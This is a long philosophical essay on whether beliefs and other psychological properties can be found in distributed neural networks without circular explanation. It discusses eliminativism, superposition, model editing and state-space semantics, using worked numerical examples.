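# Whether psychological properties can be located in distributed neural networks without circular explanation

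## Networks, psychological words and circular explanations

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple processing elements that pass numbers to one another. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks. Users and researchers often describe these models in psychological words, saying that a model believes Paris is the capital of France, flatters people or fears replacement. No single element does any of these things, so if the words apply, they apply to something that many elements do together. It is an open question whether anyone can identify this joint activity inside a network and use it to explain the network's behaviour. The main worry is that the explanation may be circular, because an observer may ascribe a property on the basis of some behaviour and then cite the property to explain that same behaviour, which adds nothing.

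### Units, weights and training

Each processing element, or unit, holds one number at a time, its activation. Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives this influence as the activation of the first unit times the weight, so an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit only adds up the influences that reach it and applies a fixed function to the sum. With a threshold of 0.65, for instance, a sum of 0.7 switches the unit on and a sum of 0.2 leaves it at zero. Another common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

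Units are arranged in layers. Input units receive the data, output units deliver the result, and hidden units lie in between. If every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, two layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them. The list of numbers that a layer's units hold at one moment is called the activation vector. It corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for each unit, and a direction in that space corresponds to a fixed proportion among the numbers.

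To train a network to tell male from female faces, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, engineers start with random weights, present a photograph, compare the output with the right answer and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Under the simplest rule, the change in a weight leading into an output unit is the learning rate times the gap between desired and actual activation times the activation of the sending unit. If the rate is 0.1, the output unit should have been at 1 but was at 0.4, and the sending unit was at 1, the weight rises by 0.06. Backpropagation extends the method to hidden units by calculating how much each contributed to the error. The engineers choose the task and the procedure but do not assign a job to any hidden unit, so they must find out afterwards what a given unit has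 come to do.

A language model is trained in the same way to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose workings *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a running sum. Each piece of text has its own activation vector, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The vector after the tenth layer is the starting vector plus everything the ten layers have added to it. Attention components move information between positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately.

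### Concepts as patterns

In a local arrangement, a network has one unit for each thing it must keep track of. Neuroscientists speak half-jokingly of a "grandmother neuron", which would fire when one thinks of one's grandmother. Training seldom produces such an arrangement. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to read English text aloud, had to treat vowels and consonants differently, but it developed no separate unit for either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysis found one characteristic pattern of activity for vowels and another for consonants, each spread across all the hidden units.

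In Hinton's (1986) classic definition of such a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Both conditions are needed because a representation may take up many units without sharing them with anything else, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out in an analysis summarised in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*. Spreading a representation in this way protects it against damage, but one could still identify a group of units that stands for that concept alone, which is no longer possible once different concepts reuse the same units.

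A layer of four units is enough to show this. Suppose the network registers how strongly a text praises something and how much of the text is in French. Each degree of praise adds the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) to the layer, and each degree of French adds (1, −1, 1, −1). When a text has both, the two contributions are added together.

| Text | Praise | French | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
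| Warm review in English | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Glowing review with a few French words | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mildly kind letter in French | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| French railway timetable | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Unit 1 holds 4 for both the glowing review and the mildly kind letter. Unit 2 holds 2 whether or not the praise comes with some French, and −2 for both the letter, which contains praise, and the timetable, which doesn't. Unit 3 repeats the values of unit 1, and unit 4 repeats those of unit 2. No unit stands for praise or for French, but the layer as a whole contains both quantities exactly. The average of the four numbers gives the praise, and the same average with the signs of units 2 and 4 reversed gives the French. If unit 4 breaks down, both quantities can still be calculated from the other three.

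The two patterns in this example are stipulated, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them, and much of what follows depends on how they do it.

### More features than units

Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues' definition requires that the pattern predict the concept's presence and that altering the pattern change behaviour. Praise and French fit into four units without disturbing each other because their directions are at right angles. Four units have room for only four such directions, so a fifth feature must overlap with at least one of the others. A classical bound shows that among any five directions in a four-dimensional space, at least one pair has a cosine with an absolute value of a quarter or more. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of another, which engineers call interference.

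A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has units, which causes some interference between the features. (Van Gelder used the same word for the mere reuse of units, which the four-unit example already has.) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two features in a single unit. The first feature sets the unit to 1 and the second sets it to −1. Someone who takes positive values for the first and negative values for the second makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they then cancel to zero, which is also the unit's value when neither is present. Such mistakes are infrequent when the features are rare. If each feature is present independently in one text out of a hundred, both are present in one text out of ten thousand.

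At least small networks do learn this solution when trained. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were frequent, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, and a ReLU filtered out part of the resulting interference.

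In language models, a single unit can respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a second network to rebuild each activation vector of a 512-unit layer from a few directions in a longer list. This produced 4,096 directions, called features, most of which were easier to interpret than the units. They left open whether a model is in some basic sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

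Superposition is one explanation of these mixed responses, but for large models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. The four-unit example has mixed units without superposition, since four units have room for two features. Bricken and colleagues give another reason, which is that training can favour mixed units. Suppose a network with one on-off unit has to predict which of four equally common continuations, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the unit fires only for A, the average error is about 0.8 on the usual measure; if it fires for both A and B, the error falls to about 0.7. Sometimes the apparent mixture may also come partly from how analysts interpret the units. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most of the units that respond to both senses of a word such as "bank" track the word's form, whichever sense it has. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by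 Shi and colleagues, found coherent themes in the texts that most strongly activate a randomly chosen direction about as often as in those that most strongly activate a trained unit.

### Psychological properties and explanations of behaviour

Here, a psychological property is a belief, desire, emotion or character trait that someone ascribes to a system. Beliefs and desires have a content, such as that it will rain or that the guests should leave, while a character trait is a more general tendency that shows on many occasions. The definition does not require that the system feel anything or that the ascription be correct. People ascribe such properties to one another mostly based on what others do and say, and then use them to explain and predict further behavior.

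An explanation of behaviour should do more than describe it. If a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, she would probably have left it at home after a dry forecast, and she may also have brought in the washing. The explanation applies beyond the case that prompted it and implies what would have happened had her belief been different.

Researchers who look inside networks usually also want something more specific, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take to be a mechanistic explanation. This is an account of how a phenomenon arises from parts that interact in an organised way, and it should show where to intervene to change the outcome. They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the inner pattern that has the causal effects, from its content, which is what the pattern is about. In the four-unit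 layer, (1, 1, 1, 1) is the vehicle and praise is the content. Finding a vehicle and establishing its content are separate tasks.

It is also not enough that a trained probe can extract information from the activations. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that the activations of suitable networks with random weights already reveal whether any two given input features are both present, even though these networks had not been trained to use this information.

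Williams and colleagues argue that one cannot determine the role of an inner part without looking at what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. This is ordinary scientific practice and not a fault in itself. But it means that behaviour is used as evidence for the inner state that is then supposed to explain behaviour, and this reasoning can become circular in four places.

### Where a circle can enter

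An explanation of a network can be circular when meanings in the network are fixed only by each other. For example, an analyst might identify the pattern for praise by its relations to the patterns for kindness and blame, and then identify those two by their relations to praise. Someone who knows no English has the same problem with a dictionary that defines "hard" as "difficult" and "difficult" as "hard". Both definitions are correct, but she still does not know what either word means.

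Definitional circularity arises when the property is just the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a man keeps interrupting people, and a colleague attributes this to his impatience. If all she means by "impatience" is that he tends to interrupt, she has repeated the observation in other words. Molière's doctor did much the same when he said that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The colleague's remark sounds like an explanation because it uses "impatience" as if the word named a cause.

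An explanation can also be circular because of how data are used. Suppose a reader compares fifty horoscope columns with her diary of the past year, picks the column that fits best, and then cites that fit as proof that its astrologer is good. Out of fifty columns, one was likely to fit rather well by luck, so she would need to test the astrologer's predictions against next year's diary. Researchers who study networks risk the same error, called circular analysis, whenever they select a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from activation vectors) or a trait vector (a direction obtained by contrasting texts that show a trait with texts that do not) and test it on the examples used to select it.

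The remaining circularity comes from too much freedom in matching one thing with another. For example, a car's number plate has the letters KXV, and its owner says they spell "Ann" in a code where K stands for A and both X and V stand for N. If he can write the key after seeing the plate, any three different letters will spell "Ann", so the name comes from the key rather than the plate. A trivial mapping between a network's states and a list of beliefs or emotions has the same defect, because it would work with almost any other network.

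### Circles of definition and loops of causes

Systems whose parts affect each other in turn can still be explained without circularity. For example, an anxious man sleeps badly, and the bad night makes him more anxious. His anxiety on Monday helps explain his bad sleep that night, which helps explain his anxiety on Tuesday. This explanation would be circular only if "anxious" meant "sleeps badly", but a questionnaire can measure his anxiety and a sleep laboratory can record his sleep, each without reference to the other.

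Networks contain many harmless loops. Some networks have recurrent connections, which carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes networks that Jeffrey Elman trained on English sentences, in which extra units saved the hidden activations and fed them back in at the next word, giving the network a simple memory. A language model writing a reply uses each word it produces as part of the input for the next one. At every step, one can state the activations before and after, and the weights that connect them, without defining either set of activations in terms of the other.

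## Whether a belief can be found when every weight stores everything

A complete list of a network's weights and activations has no entry for the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The weights that store what the network has learned about Paris also store everything else it has learned. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human minds store knowledge in this way, people have no beliefs, at least as common sense conceives of them.

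This position is called eliminativism about belief. An eliminativist puts beliefs in the same class as witches and caloric, the fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. People posited these things to explain events, found better explanations and concluded that the things did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if minds are such networks, then beliefs do not exist. They took no view on whether minds are such networks, and they expected some readers to reject the networks instead, on the grounds that people plainly do have beliefs.

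### What common sense assumes

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense makes three assumptions about beliefs, which they together call propositional modularity. First, beliefs are separate from one another. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs have contents, and everyday generalisations depend on these contents. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Third, a belief can cause actions and further beliefs on one occasion and have no effect on another.

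The last assumption matters most to their argument. They illustrate it with Alice, who had two reasons to go to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there, and she wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either reason would have been enough, but according to common sense there is still a fact about which one caused her to go. She may have gone only to see the assistant, even though she would have gone in to send e-mail if he had been away.

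The same can happen with an inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

The argument then turns to one kind of network, in which what the network has learned is spread across the weights and biases (a bias is a fixed number added to a unit's sum) and no hidden unit stands for anything in particular. The modeller must also offer the network as a theory of psychology itself, because a network that only describes the hardware on which beliefs run would not compete with common sense.

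Ramsey and colleagues argue that no separate part of such a network represents any single proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition had an effect while another did not. If these networks are the best account of human memory, that account contains nothing one could identify with a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues admit that a bad theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Elimination is justified only when the new theory posits nothing sufficiently like what the old one did, which Ramsey and colleagues say is a judgment call.

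### Two small networks

They illustrated the claim about networks by training one, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a simple proposition, such as "Dogs have fur", encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Ten of the 16 training propositions were true and six were false. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

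The network needs its hidden units because without them it could only add a score for the animal to a score for the attribute. It would then have to score fish above dogs to accept "Fish have scales" and reject "Dogs have scales", but dogs above fish to accept "Dogs have fleas" and reject "Fish have fleas". So everything the network has learned must pass through the same four hidden units. The trained network also gave correct answers to propositions it had never received, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

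Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a model that stores each proposition as a separate item, one could point to the item that had been added. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues add that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur without their weights sharing any feature, whereas common sense treats the people who believe it as a genuine kind.

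The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of adding a fact to Network A. Two networks that start from different random weights can end up with very different weights even if they learn the same propositions. A more direct test would be to look for a change to the weights of a single trained network that alters only one answer.

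### Beliefs as patterns of activity

Several critics suggested that each belief might be a pattern of activation instead. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other values. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last much longer than these patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but an activation pattern exists only while the network processes the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also objected that a person has a great many beliefs at once, while a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time.

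The critics next suggested that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when no water is nearby. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last. But they saw no way for Clouseau's disposition about the train to be active while his disposition about the hotel was idle, because the same weights underlie all his dispositions.

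These two replies assume that a single kind of state must both last for years and cause what a person thinks or does on a given day. The philosopher Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no reason to require this. Theories on which the mind manipulates sentence-like symbols don't meet the requirement either. The mind cannot store a separate symbol string for everything a person believes, so defenders of these theories treat most lasting beliefs as dispositions too. Egan suggests that weights and learning history may explain lasting beliefs, while the current pattern of activation explains the belief a person is using. If so, whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel depends on whether the pattern for it occurred while he was reasoning.

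A layer has only one activation vector at a time, but that vector may be the sum of several patterns, so it is also misleading to say that a network has only one pattern at a time. In the four-unit layer described earlier, a glowing review with a few French words gives (4, 2, 4, 2), which combines three degrees of praise with one degree of French. Suppose a later unit adds up a quarter of each value. The total is 3, and it would still be 3 without the French, because the layer would then hold (3, 3, 3, 3). The French pattern changes the activation of every unit in the layer but has no effect on the later unit. Only the praise pattern affects it, although both patterns occupy the same units.

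Ramsey and colleagues' argument has to exclude this possibility. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, take them to assume that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation that uses them is active too. Forster and Saidel built a counterexample, a network in which, as Egan describes it, one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many parts. Such an example works only if the same thing is both distributed and able to be switched on and off separately, a condition the four-unit layer meets.

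The toy networks were also poorly suited to studying Clouseau's reasoning. Network A takes in one proposition and returns one verdict without drawing intermediate conclusions, so it contains no inference in which one belief could have played a part and another could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that networks which pass signals only forwards are too weak to explain even short-term memory. If that objection is right, the absence of beliefs from these networks would be weak evidence about a network capable of human thought.

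### Which belief did the work

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to identify the active belief without looking for a separate inner state. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called if she had not believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she had never believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, even if the same weights store both.

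Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails in exactly the cases that he and his co-authors had chosen. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then count the belief about the train as inactive, although it was the only one Clouseau used.

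Stich is right about the test, but the same difficulty arises whenever a cause has a backup, in networks or elsewhere. If two lifeguards are on duty and one saves a swimmer, the other would have done so in her absence, but nobody doubts who made the rescue, since one can see who swam out. Similarly, to find out which belief Clouseau used, one would have to look at what happened between the evidence and the conclusion, because comparing his behaviour with and without the belief is not enough. A network's intermediate activations can be inspected, but to use them this way one must first identify the patterns for the two beliefs on independent grounds. Otherwise one would pick out the pattern for the belief about the train by its role in the inference and then cite it to explain the inference.

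### Descriptions that hold approximately

Even if such patterns exist, they may not behave exactly as beliefs should. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) calls the activities of single units subsymbols, because many of them together do the work of a single symbol in a conventional computer model. They stand for features finer than any concept a person would consciously use. On his account, an analyst can group subsymbols and describe the network in terms of concepts and rules, but the description will be approximate. The network will sometimes break the rules because its behavior results from many numerical influences, each of which others can outweigh.

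Smolensky compared the two kinds of description to classical and quantum mechanics. Engineers still use classical mechanics to calculate the path of a ball, although quantum mechanics is more accurate and covers more cases. The comparison suggests that "she thinks the shop is shut" may be a good description of someone's state even if the lower-level account is needed to explain why she tries the door anyway.

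In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's article, Stich thought the consequences might be much more revolutionary. Ramsey and colleagues later admitted that the move from classical to quantum mechanics arguably left the objects of the older theory in existence. They considered caloric a better comparison, since nothing in the modern theory of heat resembles that fluid. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the network's behaviour can be described in terms of beliefs, and examining single weights cannot settle that.

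Egan goes further and denies that common sense includes any view of how the brain realises beliefs. A theory can treat something as a separate cause even when nothing separate corresponds to it in a lower-level theory. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although, she suggests, the chemical structure behind it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists know exactly how the sickle cell gene differs from the normal one, but the general point does not depend on it. For example, a word processor may store the parts of a sentence at many separate memory addresses, and a user can still delete that sentence and keep the rest of the text.

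### Whether such a network explains anything

In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), the psychologist Christopher Green raises a different problem. Psychologists might learn nothing about belief from a network even if it has beliefs somewhere among its patterns. Green points out that the entities in a scientific theory usually have specific roles. In Mendel's genetics, each gene accounts for a trait. In a rule-based model of grammar, deleting the rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases produces a predictable kind of error. But there is probably no particular reason why a network contains, say, unit 123, and the network would probably do just as well without it.

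Green imagines a historian who trains a network to reproduce the course of several revolutions. The network has 72 hidden units between its inputs, such as the state of the economy, and the possible outcomes. It works very well, but its success does not show that revolutions involve 72 factors, and calling the units a distributed representation of the political situation adds no information about revolutions. Green suspects that networks often succeed because their many uninterpreted units give them so much freedom to fit the data. At the time, he thought networks could serve as theories of cognition only if researchers took them as literal models of the brain and restricted them to what neurons are known to do.

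Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place. A simulation is one tool scientists use to develop and test a theory, and the theory's terms need not refer to units. His example is Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make both visual errors and errors of meaning. Plaut and Shallice varied the task, architecture, training procedure and evaluation method, and found that damaged networks still produced much the same pattern of errors. This pattern depended on the network having formed stable attractors for familiar word meanings, which are states towards which its activity settles. The explanation therefore refers to attractors and not to any single unit.

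Goldsmith's reply works for a network that someone has analysed in this way, but it does not help the historian, who has only a successful simulation. Green's standard, that removing an item should have a specific and predictable effect, is reasonable and can be applied to patterns as well as units. In the four-unit layer, losing one unit destroys neither praise nor French, but subtracting the praise pattern removes the praise and leaves the French unchanged.

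### Changing one fact in shared weights

The same standard applies to stored facts. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out their critics' suggestion that a network might store propositions separately in some way that is hard to see. They also conceded that discovering such storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no serious reason to expect it.

A small calculation shows why one might expect it after all. Suppose a network with four input units and one output unit has to store which places are open on Sundays. Each place has its own pattern of input activations. A positive output means open and a negative one means closed. The bakery and the chemist are open and the library is closed. Weights of 0.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.25 give the right answer for all three, and every weight contributes to every answer.

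Now the library starts to open on Sundays. Adding half of the library's pattern to the weights changes all four of them, to 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Of the three stored answers, only the one for the library changes.

| Place | Input pattern | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Chemist | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Library | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
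| Café | (1, 1, −1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit does not change the network's answers for the bakery and the chemist because their patterns are at right angles to the library's. The café is also closed on Sundays, but the network now gives the wrong answer for it because the café's pattern overlaps with the library's.

Someone who knows about the café can avoid this side effect by starting again from the original weights, raising the second by 1 and lowering the fourth by 1. This changes the answer for the library and leaves the other three unchanged. But with four weights, an editor can set at most four answers independently. If the network stores more than four facts, some edits will have side effects whatever the editor does, because superposition in the weights causes interference between facts.

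The second edit also shows that a successful change need not reveal where a fact was stored. The original answer for the library was −1, and the third weight contributed −0.75 of it, more than any other. Someone looking for where the fact was stored would probably have chosen that weight, but the second edit doesn't change it. So even in a network with four weights, the place that contributes most to an answer can differ from the best place to change that answer.

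With language models, engineers call this kind of change model editing. They alter some of a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, then check what else has changed. To test Ramsey and colleagues' argument, they need to do more than ask the same question again. A model that names a new capital for France only in response to one exact wording may have learned little more than a new phrase. The edited model should also give the new answer when the question is worded differently, and its answers about Spain should stay the same.

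However, an edited model should also change its answers to questions that depend on the new fact, because human beliefs are separate only up to a point. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. If the model names the new capital but still places the French government in Paris, the edit has separated the fact more sharply than common sense separates beliefs. If its answers about Spain also change, the separation is too weak. Ramsey and colleagues are less strict about this, since they accept that Henry may fail to draw even an obvious conclusion from what he knows.

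The calculation weakens the premise that propositions sharing all of a network's weights cannot be stored or activated separately, but it leaves the account of common sense more or less intact. For a large language model, it shows only that separate storage is possible in shared weights. How separate the stored facts are depends on how much their patterns overlap, which can vary between facts in the same model. The answer may then be a matter of degree, whereas Ramsey and colleagues' argument requires that the question make no sense at all.

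### If no fact could be changed alone

If every edit to a network did disturb everything else, common sense would be wrong about how that network stores information, but the network might still have beliefs. Stich himself came to doubt, soon after the original paper, that one could conclude otherwise. Inferring that there are no beliefs because common sense says many false things about them requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers only to something that fits nearly everything people say about beliefs, a few mistakes are enough to show that beliefs don't exist, and the same reasoning would rule out most other things people talk about. If it refers to whatever inner state people have been talking about, as the philosopher William Lycan proposed, beliefs could exist even if people were wrong about almost everything they said about them. But then it is hard to explain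 why phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, was not simply oxygen under a mistaken description.

Ramsey and colleagues had hoped for a theory between these two. Stich later concluded that no theory is correct for cases of this kind, and that the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false.

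## Whether relations among patterns can fix what each one means

Saying which belief Inspector Clouseau relied on requires first knowing which pattern in his head is about the train and which is about the hotel. Single units can't settle this, since none of them stands for anything in particular. A common answer is that a pattern gets its meaning from its place among the other patterns. The pattern for red would then stand for red because it lies nearer to the pattern for orange than to the pattern for blue, and so on for the other colours.

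Explaining what patterns mean only by their relations to one another is circular. Pattern A means what it does because of its distances from B and C, while B and C mean what they do partly because of their distances from A. Similarly, a list of age differences may show that Ann is two years older than Ben and five years older than Carl, but not how old any of them is. One birth certificate would settle all three ages, and the dispute over networks is largely about whether patterns also need some fact from outside their relations to one another.

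### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland has defended the best-known version of this answer, state-space semantics, since the late 1980s. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) identifies concepts with points, regions or paths in the space of activation vectors. In one example, a simplified space for faces, each dimension corresponds to a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and similar faces lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, add that the account explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster after a related one.

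The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore have argued against Churchland since 1992. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they point out that closeness in the space depends on what the dimensions stand for. If one replaces the nose-width dimension with one for the weight of the face's owner, closeness no longer predicts which faces look alike. Something must therefore settle what each dimension means. If the concept of a particular face gets its content from its position on the nose dimension, the nose dimension cannot get its content from the faces located on it. One could give the dimension a position in some further space, but then the dimensions of that space would need explaining.

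Fodor and Lepore's other main objection is that state-space semantics defines similarity only for concepts on the same dimensions, so it cannot compare the concepts of people whose spaces have different dimensions. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, so the theory cannot determine whether they have similar concepts of Nebraska. The problem is acute for neural networks, because two networks can have different numbers of units and share no dimensions at all.

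Semantic holism is the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. If it is true, two people who differ on anything may never share a belief. This matters for psychological explanation because a generalisation about people who believe that there is a dog nearby would then apply to one person at most.

Churchland replies that similar contents are enough. Fodor and Lepore doubt this because any two things are similar in some respect, and it matters which. Someone who wants a diamond will not be happy with an imitation, however similar it is. The example shows that we cannot freely swap similar contents in an explanation, but it does not show that closeness in a network is a problem, because later layers can treat two distinct patterns quite differently however close they are.

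### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations fix meaning, but argue that we can compare these relations across networks. They propose ignoring the dimensions and comparing the distances between points. For example, an experimenter could show a red, a green and a yellow card to a network with two hidden units and to another with three, then compare the distances between the three resulting points in one network with those in the other.

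| Card | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Green | (7, 2) | (13, 7, 15) |
| Yellow | (4, 6) | (11, 12, 1) |

The distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding units. For red and yellow in the first network, the differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. In the second network, the differences are 10, 11 and −2, so the distance is the square root of 100 + 121 + 4, which is 15. The distances for red–green, red–yellow and green–yellow are 6, 5 and 5 in the first network and 18, 15 and 15 in the second.

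The measure is the correlation between the two lists, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely they rise and fall together. Here it is exactly 1, because every distance in the second network is three times its counterpart in the first. On this measure the two networks represent the colours in the same way, although they have different numbers of units and no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

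The measure is slightly too permissive, because a correlation also stays the same when every distance shrinks by a fixed amount. Subtracting 4 from each distance in the first network leaves 2, 1 and 1. These still correlate perfectly with the second network's distances, but the three patterns no longer form a triangle, because yellow now lies halfway between red and green on a straight line.

Laakso and Cottrell applied the measure to networks they had trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gave 196,251 distances to compare. They supplied the samples in four formats, which they likened to the senses of different species. Three formats encoded how much light each sample gave off at various wavelengths, as decimals, as binary numbers or as overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's serial number.

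Networks that received the same format but started from different random weights always correlated above 0.87. Across the three light-based formats, the correlations were all above 0.8. Before training, the decimal and bump inputs already correlated almost perfectly, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both, so the agreement across formats is less impressive than it sounds. Serial numbers are a harder test because the distances between them were almost unrelated to those between the light measurements. Networks trained on serial numbers agreed somewhat less with the others.

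In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks that received the same input format correlated at 0.93 on average, but networks trained on light measurements correlated with those trained on serial numbers at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the lower correlation mostly to shorter training. If they are right, agreement between "species" requires a good deal of training but hardly depends on the number of units.

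All these networks also learned from the same five colour names. The experimenters decided which samples belonged together, and backpropagation trained each network to group them the same way. The shared distances may result as much from the names as from the colours.

Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the wrong question. The dimensions in the experiment were units, whereas Fodor and Lepore had meant properties, such as how animate something is. They argued that two brains could be in similar states without having similar thoughts. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, although one of them thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The example works against its target, Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space might fit inside a larger one. Laakso and Cottrell's measure handles the example better, because if someone's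 pattern for rocks lies among the patterns for animals, its distance from the turtle pattern will be unusual and the correlation will fall.

How similar two people's patterns must be for them to share a concept is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Calvo Garzón's (2003) objection that people know very different things about their grandmothers, including their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows affects the pattern, two people's patterns for "grandmother" will have little in common. An analyst could leave out the personal details, but would first have to decide which facts belong to the meaning of the word, a decision the similarity measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

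### Exchanging the labels

To calculate a correlation, one must first know which point in one network goes with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell paired points caused by the same colour. Churchland concedes this in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, the book that contains his 2007 essay, and mentions the philosopher Evan Tiffany's complaint that this pairing looks like cheating. If meaning depends only on relations inside a network, outside causes should not be needed to pair the points. Churchland answers that the geometry is enough to pair them.

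To show how far this can work, the table gives the distances for the three cards when the labels in the second network are correct and when two of them are swapped.

| Pair | First network | Second network, correct labels | Red and green exchanged | Red and yellow exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 6 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Red–yellow | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Green–yellow | 5 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
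| Correlation with first network | – | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

There are six ways to pair three points with three others. The correct pairing and the one that swaps red and green both give a correlation of 1, and the other four give −0.5. So the distances identify yellow, which is equally far from the other two colours, but red and green can be swapped without changing any distance. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 would have only one perfect match. The same is probably true of most large and irregular sets of points, so Churchland may well be right that one can pair the points of two networks without using information from outside them.

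Pairing patterns by their relations does not establish what they are about. Two copies of a map without place names match perfectly, but someone who has both still does not know which country they show. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that if any relation may count, any collection with enough members has any structure one likes.

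Suppose someone claims that the pattern for red really stands for a teapot, the pattern for green for the Moon and the pattern for yellow for last Tuesday. He stipulates that the teapot and the Moon are 6 apart and that Tuesday is 5 from each. Every distance in the first network then corresponds to a "distance" between these three things. If this correspondence is enough to give the patterns their meanings, the distances between the patterns show only that they stand for three different things.

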